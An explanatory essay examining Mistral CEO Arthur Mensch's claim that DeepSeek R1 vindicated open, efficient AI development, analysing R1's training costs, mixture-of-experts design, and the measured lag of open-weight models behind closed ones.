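# Arthur Mensch's reading of DeepSeek as a case for open, efficient AI

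## What DeepSeek released and what Mensch said about it

Arthur Mensch is a co-founder and the chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops large language models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as one of OpenAI's best and that anyone could download. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs. In interviews over the next two months, Mensch welcomed DeepSeek's success as good news for companies that, like his own, publish their models and spend far less than the largest American developers. He argued that strong models need less money than many people thought, and that developers who share their work progress faster.

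### Mistral AI in January 2025

Mensch founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. He came from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and they came from Meta, according to Rojas (2025) in *Does Mistral—the French AI underdog—have what it takes*, a profile for the news agency AFP. At DeepMind, Mensch had co-authored the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, which showed that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. For the same amount of computation, a smaller model trained on more text performed better. Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, was also small. Mixtral followed that December, in the same week that Midha and Mensch (2023) discussed the case for keeping AI open in *Safety in Numbers*. Mixtral is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's parameters to process each piece of text,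 which reduces the computation needed.

By early 2025 Mistral had raised about $1 billion, compared with $18 billion for OpenAI and $8 billion for Anthropic (Goldman, 2025, *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*). Mistral had about 200 employees, 60 of them researchers. Mensch told Goldman that he kept coding and doing science for the first four or five months but now spent most of his time on sales and product. He was therefore commenting on DeepSeek as both a trained researcher and a CEO who needed to win customers.

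Mistral kept some of its models unpublished and sold them only through its own service and cloud companies. After it formed a partnership with Microsoft in 2024, critics accused it of abandoning its open-source principles. Mensch answered that the paid models, subscriptions and a platform for businesses brought in the revenue while the company stayed committed to open source.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

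Users of a closed model send prompts to the maker's service and receive outputs, but never get the model itself. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and usually the code for running it. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines, modify it and train it further. They usually cannot rebuild it from scratch, because the maker keeps the training data private.

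For that reason, some specialists reserve the term "open source" for models whose makers also disclose the data. Goldman noted that Mistral and almost all other open-weight developers do not. DeepSeek and Mensch both use the term in the looser sense. When Goldman raised the matter, Mensch replied that Mistral was "as open as you can be". He said it shared its weights and many findings about how it built its models, but kept some trade secrets for its work with customers.

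Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone modify a model and use it commercially, but some open-weight models come with tighter terms. Mensch criticised Meta's models for this, although Mistral had released some of its own under a restrictive research licence.

### R1 and the fall in technology shares

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) said that R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's closed reasoning model o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning. It credited large-scale reinforcement learning late in training, with few human-labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a scoring rule rewards successful attempts, and the model becomes more likely to produce similar ones. According to the technical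 report, as quoted by VentureBeat, the developers fine-tuned the model on new data near the end of training and then ran another round of reinforcement learning on prompts from every kind of task.

Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had made by distillation, which means training them on R1's outputs. It expressly allowed other developers to do the same.

The price attracted as much attention as the performance. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens (tokens are the small units of text that developers bill by). VentureBeat gave OpenAI's prices for o1 as $15 and $60, both about 27 times as much. These are prices for using a finished model and are weak evidence of what it cost to train.

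Technology shares fell on Monday 27 January, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. OODA Loop's *Mistral Small 3 brings open-source AI to the masses* connected the loss with DeepSeek's claim that it had trained a competitive model for $5.6 million. That figure covers only the final training run of V3, the base model for R1. Investors had valued Nvidia on the expectation that American technology companies would keep buying more chips every year, which looked too high if a developer could match OpenAI with far fewer. R1's weights, technical report and prices had already been public for a week, so the fall came from a change in how investors understood the release.

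The French international-affairs institute Ifri (2025) thought the alarm disproportionate, comparing it with the American reaction to Huawei's smartphones with advanced chips and describing both as part of a recurring media frenzy. On 18 March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still responding to the worry at GTC, the company's annual conference. He presented software that could make R1 run 30 times more efficiently, as Dyos (2025) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called GTC a Super Bowl where there are no losers*. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), called the resulting panic the most intense since DeepSeek's.

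### What Mensch said, in order

No comment by Mensch on R1 is on record from the first days after its release. On 16 January, four days before the release, Rojas quoted him as saying that capital needs were "definitely not going down". On 21 January, the day after the release, Mensch spoke to Bloomberg Television at Davos. Berthelot and Lacqua (2025) reported on the interview in *French AI champion Mistral isn't for sale, CEO Mensch says*, focusing on Mistral's independence.

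On 30 January, Mistral responded to R1 with a company statement that is sometimes taken for a remark by Mensch. It appeared in the announcement of Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3* (2025), under the byline "Mistral AI Team". The team called R1 "a great and complementary piece of open-source technology", and AFP's *France's Mistral hails DeepSeek's AI model* (2025) circulated the phrase worldwide. "Complementary" had a technical meaning here. Mistral had trained Small 3, a 24-billion-parameter model, without reinforcement learning, so it was at an earlier stage of production than R1, and other developers could add reasoning abilities to it.

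In the same announcement, Mistral renewed its commitment to the Apache 2.0 licence for its general-purpose models. The Decoder described this as a move away from the restrictive research licence, though specialised commercial models would remain on sale. Mistral did not give DeepSeek as the reason, but some influence is plausible because the announcement came ten days after DeepSeek released a stronger model on more generous terms.

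The earliest remark on DeepSeek that can be traced to Mensch himself dates from 6 February, seventeen days after the release, when Florence Loeve of Reuters interviewed him about Mistral's new chatbot app. "DeepSeek is something we've been waiting for," he said, adding that he knew the company well and that its latest work had not surprised him. He said DeepSeek had benefited from technology that Mistral shared in 2023, and that Mistral, which builds products on open-source technology, benefited whenever someone released more of it. Three days later he told the French broadcaster TF1 that Mistral would put several billion euros into a data centre, according to Malay Mail's *French AI startup Mistral to invest several billion in first data centre* (2025).

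Mensch gave his fullest response to Business Insider, in an interview that Adebayo (2025) summarised on 16 February in *Mistral CEO calls DeepSeek's success a win for the open-source ecosystem*. Mensch called DeepSeek the Mistral of China and spoke of "a great moment for open-source models". He said he had always expected open source to prevail because of a "flywheel" in which each developer builds on what the others publish, making the whole process more efficient. He added that Mistral was well capitalised, but "we're not spending hundreds of billions".

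On 7 March, The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Mensch from the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. According to PYMNTS's *Mistral AI CEO Arthur Mensch*, he again described open source as companies "building on top of one another" and predicted that Mistral's coming models would outperform DeepSeek's latest. An account on Investing.com, *Mistral AI to launch models surpassing DeepSeek, leveraging open source* (2025), adds that Mensch saw DeepSeek more as a contributor to open source than as a competitor, and thought that any start-up could remain the top model provider only briefly. This account is a weaker source because Investing.com produced it with the help of AI and paraphrases Mensch on both points.

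In her 20 March interview with Mensch for Fortune, Goldman makes the comparison with DeepSeek herself. She quotes Mensch only on Mistral's own openness, its customers and Europe. The interview is nonetheless often listed among his responses to DeepSeek.

On 21 March, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, a backer of Mistral, posted a podcast with Mensch and Huang, *Jensen Huang, Anjney Midha and Arthur Mensch on Winning the Global AI Race* (2025). The most developed version of Mensch's argument is in a Chinese translation of the whole conversation, Roger's Note's *Nvidia CEO 黃仁勳和Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch 談如何贏得全球人工智慧競賽* (2025). Mensch argued that AI advanced quickly between 2010 and 2020 because every laboratory built on the others' published work, and that this exchange faded once OpenAI had its first large language models. He and his co-founders started Mistral to revive it. By his account,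 Mistral released models, Meta followed, then Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released stronger ones, and everyone benefited.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared Mensch's reading. He had already written on LinkedIn in January that the correct lesson of DeepSeek was that "open source models are surpassing proprietary ones". Meta also published its models' weights. But Sifted's *Mistral CEO rules out IPO for now, doubles down on open-source* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's rise had raised doubts about whether companies that build models could survive, and had fed speculation about Mistral's future. Mistral had made its name with good models at low cost, and the Chinese company had now produced a stronger model at low cost.

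### The argument in four steps

"Vindication" fairly describes Mensch's position because he had held it long before R1, though he did not use the word in any of these remarks. In May 2024 he told TIME that he saw no risk in open-sourcing models: "I only see benefits." He never set out his case as a single chain of reasoning, so the following argument puts his separate remarks in order.

1. Developers can build strong models for much less money than the largest American companies spend. Mensch said this about Mistral. That R1 proves it is an inference from the setting of the Business Insider interview, since none of his quoted remarks rests on DeepSeek's training cost. The claim is also relative. He did not think that AI was becoming cheap overall: in the podcast he expected systems that work on a task for twenty minutes at a time to put more load on data centres.

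2. Developers who share their weights improve on one another's work. Mensch stated this outright, and he repeated it in some form to Reuters, Business Insider, the Wall Street Journal and Andreessen Horowitz.

3. A closed developer's lead is therefore brief. He stated half of this. The remark on Investing.com concerns any leading provider, open or closed, and the "therefore" is a reconstruction. If he was right about every provider, the point is awkward for Mistral too. Goldman observed that performance advantages wear off so quickly that even OpenAI and Anthropic might never make a profit, let alone a smaller company.

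4. Investors and governments should therefore favour open, efficient developers. For early 2025 this is mostly inferred. Mensch came closest to it in the podcast, where he argued that a country that cuts itself off from the open exchange will find it too expensive to stay competitive, and that American export controls on weights would not stop Europeans and Asians from carrying on together. That is an argument against restricting open models, and a case for preferring them needs more. A year later he was closer to making one: in PYMNTS's *Mistral CEO Bets on Open-Source and Local AI*, a report from February 2026, he described the contest in AI as one between open and closed systems, with Europe betting on open source.

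R1 was both cheap to use and open, but efficiency and openness are separate properties, since a closed developer can find the same savings and keep them secret, and an open one can give away a model that was expensive to build. The first two steps are also in tension. If DeepSeek spent little because it could build on work that others had already paid for, the cost of R1 understates what it takes to reach the same level without that work. AFP reported in January that some Americans were accusing DeepSeek of relying on OpenAI's models in this way. If they were right, R1 owed part of its strength to a closed developer, which Mensch's account of the flywheel leaves out.

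## Efficiency and how much compute a strong model needs

In February 2025 Mensch said, "It doesn't take $100 billion to make enterprises adopt a technology." His remark is about businesses adopting AI, not about the cost of training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date. An insurer that wants software to sort claims may do well with a model that cost a few million dollars to train, even if the best model cost a hundred times as much. Many people concluded from R1 that a developer could now reach the frontier on a small budget. Mensch's remark does not depend on that broader conclusion, which needs different evidence.

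### Mensch's research on training budgets

Mensch was one of four equal lead authors on the Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The paper examines how a developer with a fixed amount of compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, should divide it between a larger model and more text. The team trained over 400 models and found that the two should grow in equal proportion, so a developer who doubles the number of parameters should also double the number of training tokens. Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, a developer with four times the compute should double both.

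The usual rule of thumb drawn from the paper is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio is best only for minimising training error on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use deliberately train a small model on far more text than this, because a small model costs less each time someone runs it.

Chinchilla therefore showed how to use a given amount of compute well. It gave no reason to think that a small amount could match a large one, since its measurements imply that a developer with more compute, divided in the right proportion between model size and training data, gets a better model.

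### How DeepSeek cut the cost

DeepSeek made most of its savings in V3, R1's base model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, on each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called "experts", plus one more that processes every token. For each token, the model scores the 256 experts, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores and combines their outputs. If a few experts received most of the tokens, the chips holding the others would sit idle. DeepSeek's training software therefore adjusts an offset to each expert's score after every step, making overloaded experts less likely to be chosen and the others more likely.

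*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the use of mixture of experts in language models to Google's GShard in 2020 and Mistral's Mixtral, and concludes that V3's architecture built on earlier work. DeepSeek extended the approach by using more and smaller experts.

DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where 16 bits are common. Chips process shorter numbers faster and need less memory to hold them, but rounding errors can spoil the training. DeepSeek reported that it was the first to show the method working on a model of this size.

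V3 also saves memory, which matters mainly for inference, the running of a trained model. While a model writes, it stores numbers about every earlier token so that it does not have to recompute them, and in a long conversation these numbers fill the chips' memory. V3 keeps a compressed version and reconstructs what it needs. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by the research group Epoch AI, points out that the chips then have to do more arithmetic for each token they produce.

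When a model is split into experts, the experts sit on different chips and tokens have to travel between them, which takes time. Epoch AI calculated that a single leg of this traffic could have taken 11 days over the slower network links, in a run that lasted about 55 days. DeepSeek scheduled the traffic to overlap with computation and steered tokens towards experts on neighbouring chips. Epoch AI estimated that the chips still reached only about 23% of their theoretical speed.

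DeepSeek developed R1 from V3 using reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. A program compares the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs tests on code. The training method then scores each answer relative to the average of a group written for the same question. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reported that this training alone raised the score of R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, from 15.6% to 77.9% on a competition for American high-school students. But R1-Zero's answers mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added several thousand curated examples and further rounds of training to produce R1.

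### Where the $5.6 million comes from

According to DeepSeek's technical report, the main training of V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending it to longer texts took 119,000, and the final adjustments took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip with slower connections than the H100 that American developers used. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total cost would be $5.576 million.

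A standard estimate offers a check. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to run the token through the model and four to work out the corrections. For a mixture of experts only the active parameters count, a convention that *UberWeb* (2026) also follows:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI did the same calculation and found no sign that DeepSeek had understated its costs. If anything, the reported GPU hours were high for that amount of computation.

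Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, is a useful comparison because Meta published the same kinds of figures for it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the parameter, token and operation counts, and Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* reproduces the chip-hours from Meta's model card.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
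| Parameters active per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours | 2.79 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $5.6 million | $61.7 million |

Meta used about eleven times as many chip-hours to train Llama as DeepSeek used for V3, and in DeepSeek's own tests V3 was the better model. The two companies trained on nearly the same amount of text, so almost all of the difference in chip-hours comes from the number of active parameters. Dividing operations by chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip for both, so DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic probably only made up for the time spent sending data to and from the experts. Meta also chose not to use mixture of experts, to keep its training stable, so the comparison with Llama favors DeepSeek.

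Turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, for 147,000 chip-hours at the same assumed price. This figure was unknown until September 2025, when Guo and colleagues published it in the supplement to their *Nature* paper. Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) assigns 101,000 of the hours to R1-Zero, 5,000 to creating training data and 41,000 to R1 itself. Training V3 and turning it into R1 come to about $5.9 million together, well below the tens of millions that rival models are thought to have cost, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

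### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that its total excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also omits staff and the experiments with a smaller model that preceded R1. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, objected that people were treating the rental value of one run as the full cost of creating R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, which it had tuned closely to its software. At $25,000 each, a price Mowshowitz quotes for an H100, that many chips would cost about $51 million, excluding buildings, networking and electricity.

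DeepSeek may have owned far more chips than it used to train the model. Reports in January 2025 said it had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, worth around $1 billion, though nobody outside the company could confirm the number. If it is right, DeepSeek spent heavily overall, even though it trained one model cheaply. A newcomer with $6 million could rent the chip-hours, but would still need the people and the failed experiments that DeepSeek needed to work out how to train the model.

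### Efficiency and scale as complements

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written in the week after R1's release, Dario Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure but disputed the conclusions people drew from it. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, and the essay argues for tighter American controls on chip exports, so he had reasons to play down the achievement, but part of his argument can be checked.

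Amodei wrote that costs had been falling all along because developers constantly find ways to get the same ability from less compute. He guessed that these improvements together cut costs by a factor of about four per year. V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, so on the trend alone, a model of equal quality should have cost three to four times less. Amodei judged V3 to be somewhat weaker, by about another factor of two, and so expected it to cost about eight times less. He disclosed that one of the older models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 was about four to nine times cheaper, which is roughly on his trend. The yearly factor and the adjustment for quality are both his own estimates, and different ones could make V3 look better than the trend. But his disclosure shows that the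 popular contrast between $6 million and billions is wrong.

The other half of Amodei's argument concerns what developers do with the savings. Suppose a model's ability depends on the product of compute and efficiency. A method that doubles efficiency lets a small developer reach the old level with half the compute, and lets a large developer who keeps the same budget reach a higher level. Amodei expected companies to choose the second course because better models are worth so much to them. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar point in a post that Mowshowitz collected, calling algorithmic breakthroughs and scaling "complementary, not in competition".

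DeepSeek's openness strengthens this objection, because developers with ten times its compute could apply the methods it published. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, Brundage therefore expected the savings to benefit the companies with the most computing power. Large budgets also help produce such savings. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

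R1's cost is consistent with Amodei's account of its timing. In early 2025 developers had only begun to apply reinforcement learning to reasoning, and he thought that raising spending on this stage from $0.1 million to $1 million still brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore produce a good reasoning model if they had a strong base model. He predicted that this period would soon end as budgets for the stage rose to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

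DeepSeek's engineering was still an achievement. Epoch AI noted that Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as V3 and performed significantly worse, and attributed the difference to DeepSeek's better methods. It also estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories in efficiency. If that estimate is right, R1 shows that DeepSeek was a capable follower close behind the leaders, but it doesn't show whether the leaders could have reached their position with fewer resources.

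### Cheaper AI and the demand for compute

Lower costs could also increase the total compute the world uses. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. A method that halves the compute needed for each answer increases total use only if people then ask for more than twice as many answers of the same length.

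Reasoning models make that easier to reach because they use more tokens per answer. Brown (2026) says in *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides for Stanford, that a ChatGPT query had cost less than a penny without reasoning, and that reasoning models made inference a new place to use compute. Cheap tokens also make new uses worthwhile. *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI's trillion-dollar assumption* (2025) includes the prediction that companies would need more data centres just to answer requests from millions of apps built on OpenAI's models.

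Mowshowitz cited the Jevons effect within days of the fall in Nvidia's shares, and quoted Morgan Stanley's finding that industry sources saw no effect on plans to buy chips. In May 2025 Ifri still pointed to massive American investment in AI. These reports count against the idea that R1 had made large data centres unnecessary. They are weaker evidence for the Jevons effect, since companies might have been following plans made before R1. R1's price is also a poor guide to how much compute it saves, because Epoch AI attributed most of the gap between R1's price and o1's to OpenAI's larger profit margin, which doesn't affect compute use.

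### Customers who do not need the frontier

The best reply on Mensch's behalf is to accept nearly everything Amodei wrote. If the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of four each year, a model that cost $40 million to train costs $10 million a year later and $2.5 million the year after that. A business that needs only that level of ability gains each time the cost falls, whatever the leading companies spend on the next model. It may care more about running the model on its own machines and adapting it to its own data. Computer Weekly's *How Mistral is driving growth through open source and enterprise AI* reports that Mensch presented Mistral in these terms at a conference in Singapore, where he spoke of letting companies and governments customise and control AI without depending on outsiders.

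A weakness of this reply is that some good small models depend on large ones. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama models, and DeepSeek made its six small reasoning models from R1's outputs. A business that uses a small model can therefore still rely on a large one that somebody else paid for. Closed developers can also sell cheap models, so low cost alone is no reason to prefer an open developer. Amodei noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released fifteen months after the original GPT-4, outscored it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price.

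By 2026 the models of V3's generation had fallen far behind. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks that model 169th of 248 on an index that combines many benchmarks, down from second of 67 at its release. It scores 128 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, while the best model scores 173. On the hardest problems of one mathematics benchmark, Llama gets 50% and the best model 98%. DeepSeek had presented V3 as comparable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its $5.6 million bought roughly the frontier performance of mid-2024, which was much less competitive two years later.

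On these numbers, Mensch's customers can keep using a 2024 model if it could already do their task, but those who found such models too unreliable have good reason to want the newer ones. The index does not include what the newer models cost to train, so it can't show how much of their advantage came from money. Brown's 2026 slides attribute the progress since 2019 primarily to scaling data and compute, though Brown works for one of the largest spenders.

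Mensch never treated efficiency as a substitute for compute at Mistral. By May 2024 he had told the podcast 20VC that compute was still the company's bottleneck, because it had only a few percent as many chips as its competitors. By 2026 he was calling for far more computing power in Europe.

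## Open weights and whether sharing lets smaller labs catch up

Mensch describes a flywheel in which developers start from what others have published, so none of them stays ahead for long. This is plausible, but knowledge moves between AI companies in several ways, and most don't require anyone to publish weights.

### What passes between laboratories

Labs can learn from a paper without having the model it describes. Google described GShard, an early mixture-of-experts system, without releasing the model, and both Mistral and DeepSeek could still learn from it. In 2025, Mistral built Magistral, its first reasoning model, using the group-scoring method that DeepSeek had described in a paper the year before. DeepSeek's openness helped Mistral, but the paper would have been enough without the weights because Mistral applied the method to its own models.

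Open weights save companies money because they can download a finished model and avoid the main training run. DeepSeek's six small reasoning models, for instance, started from weights that Alibaba and Meta had published. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, is a commercial example. By June 2026, the cost of AI models had pushed its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, from about 50% to minus 50%. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that the margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.

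Distillation needs only a model's outputs, so it also works on closed models. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's answers. Open weights make distillation easier because nobody can cut off the user's account and the user can see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which is more informative than the text alone.

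Much of the remaining know-how moves between labs when people change jobs. Mensch estimated in a 2024 TIME interview that Mistral had hired about 15 people who knew how to train large language models, perhaps 10% of everyone in the world who did then. His interviewer cited a Mistral executive's claim that more than half of the team behind Meta's Llama had joined Mistral. Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Mensch and European AI, lists skills that papers often leave out, such as scheduling tens of thousands of chips, cleaning data and rescuing a training run that has gone wrong.

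Labs hardly ever share their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included its data recipe. Mensch told TIME that much of Mistral's intellectual property lay in how it selects and treats data. The European Open Source AI Index judged in December 2025 that the Mistral 3 models set no new standard for openness. A smaller lab can therefore copy a published design without knowing how to train an equally good model.

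### Did DeepSeek build on Mixtral?

In January 2026 Mensch reportedly gave an interviewer an example of the flywheel: DeepSeek-V3 had adopted the architecture that Mistral introduced with Mixtral. Critics objected that DeepSeek had developed its own design at the same time, and the dates support them. Mistral published its Mixtral paper on 8 January 2024, and DeepSeek published the paper on its own design, DeepSeekMoE, on 11 January. Mixtral's weights had been public since December, but a month is very little time to design, train and test a different model.

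The designs also differ in a way that matters for V3. Mixtral has eight large experts in each layer and sends every token to two of them, which allows 28 different pairs. DeepSeek's researchers thought that with so few experts each one had to handle unrelated kinds of text, while several wasted space learning the same common knowledge. They made two changes:

- They cut the experts into smaller pieces and used more of them at once. In the paper's example, choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations. Splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 of the 64 pieces takes the same computation and allows about 4.4 billion.
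- They set some experts aside to process every token, so that these could hold the common knowledge and the others could specialise.

V3 has 256 small experts and one that is always active, a design that descends from DeepSeekMoE. It shares with Mixtral the general idea of activating only some experts, which both companies took from earlier research. Mensch has a better case for a looser influence, because Mixtral was the first widely used open-weight model of this type and showed other developers that the approach could compete with much larger conventional models. The timeline in *Open Language Models*, which Lambert (2026) presented to students at Harvard, places Mixtral five months before DeepSeek-V2 and a year before V3.

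Nearly two years later, Mistral reportedly borrowed from DeepSeek in turn. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, against 671 billion for V3, and is said to follow V3's architecture closely, with fewer and larger experts. If so, it's better evidence for the flywheel than the example Mensch chose, since Mistral had fallen behind DeepSeek and adopted its published design. But access to that design was not enough to keep Mistral near the front. By October 2026, Large 3 scored 9 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best open-weight models scored above 40, though most of those were much newer, so the comparison is not a fair measure of Large 3 for its time.

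### How far open models trail closed ones

If sharing lets open developers catch up, the gap between open and closed models should be small or shrinking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap in days using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. R1 was 130 days behind at release. Llama 3.1 405B had been 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175.

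On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 and the best closed one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude had reached 337 ninety-three days before. This lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

Other analyses use different tests. Epoch AI averages the lag over 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares benchmarks with public questions to those with secret questions, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* follows Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index over time. Mozilla estimates the lag from the length of the tasks models can complete, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and computer security.

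| Source | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days (best overall), 177 days (best American) |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Intelligence Index, best open model in mid-2026 | 3.4 months |
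| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months (public), 8–10 months (private) |
| Barry | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

The most important difference in the table is between public and private benchmarks. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen but not to secret ones. The longer lag on private tests suggests that the usual estimate of three to four months understates how far behind open models are.

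A lag of a few months can matter a great deal. Mozilla's figures imply that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so over a lag of 4.4 months it grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74. When the best closed model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, the best open one does so on tasks of about 7 hours. A customer whose tasks are shorter than that can use either. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, calls this "perpetual catch-up" because the price of a task collapses once an open model can do it, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable.

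Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the measure. On the Intelligence Index, it peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek-V3 and has since fallen to between two and three and a half months. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the gap smallest around the release of R1, and Raschka's figures show no clear trend. R1 therefore looks less like the point where the gap began to close steadily than Mensch's account would suggest. Yann LeCun's statement in January 2025 that open models were surpassing closed ones has not come true. Mozilla noted that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on the Intelligence Index were closed and the next four were open.

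Mensch has continued to play down the gap. At Davos in January 2026 he called the idea that China was lagging in AI a "fairy tale" and said "China is not behind the West" (Slashdot, *China Lagging in AI Is a 'Fairy Tale,' Mistral CEO Says*, 2026). TahawulTech's *Mistral head suggests that China is not behind the West in AI* reports that he was answering Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had put the gap at about six months. Measurements since then are closer to Hassabis's estimate. In September Mensch made the more defensible claim that the American labs' lead was "not extremely large", as Constantin (2026) reported in *'A cover for the negligence'*.

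It's also hard to tell from these figures how much of the catching up comes from sharing and how much from money, distillation and hiring. The gap would probably be wider if nobody published, but closed developers use open research too, so openness doesn't obviously favour the labs that share. Many of the leading developers of open models, such as Alibaba, Xiaomi and Amazon, are also not small.

Mensch's prediction that leads would be short holds up better among open developers. In January 2025 DeepSeek had the strongest open model. In October 2026 its highest-ranked model was seventh among open models on the Intelligence Index, behind models from Xiaomi, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba and one place ahead of Mistral's.

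### Chinese open models as competitors

The drawback of a thriving open ecosystem for Mistral is that its customers can also use other developers' models. Ecosia, a search engine based in Berlin, replaced OpenAI with Mistral in May 2026 and left Mistral within five months. It now uses the German platform Melious, which hosts open-weight models including Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi. Ecosia's founder, Christian Kroll, said the change had roughly halved costs and improved quality.

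All accounts of Ecosia's switch from Mistral go back to an interview with Kroll that Politico published on 6 October. TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026) credits Politico, and by late November Huxiu was repeating the halved cost as fact. But the Korean reporter 송 (2026), in *에코시아, 5개월 만에 미스트랄 버리고 큐원·GLM·키미 채택…“비용 절반” 주장*, noted that Politico gave no starting cost, benchmark or invoice to support the claim. Ecosia had also been using Mistral's small models, so Kroll's complaint that Mistral was a year behind its competitors was not based on its best models. Kroll also had reasons unrelated to model quality. Mistral's servers were often overloaded, and he disliked its dependence on foreign investors and France's reliance on nuclear power.

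Even so, the case shows how open weights weaken a supplier's hold on its customers. Melious can run Chinese models on servers in eight EU countries, keep the data in Europe and switch between developers as better models appear. In July 2026 Mensch had urged businesses to choose open models because closed providers were gaining "immense leverage" over them. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, noted that this warning was also a pitch for Mistral's products. When Ecosia left Mistral, it used the freedom to change suppliers that Mensch had recommended. Kroll also made a version of Mensch's 2025 argument, that Europe could compete by building on other people's open models without spending billions to train its own.

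Mistral had already begun to rely less on having the best open model. In *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, the research firm Sacra dates the change to DeepSeek's V3 and R1, after which Mistral concentrated on installing and adapting models for banks and industrial companies. Sacra estimates that Mistral's annualised revenue rose about twentyfold in a year, to $400 million in January 2026. Mistral has succeeded commercially while publishing weights, though much of what its customers pay for is service.

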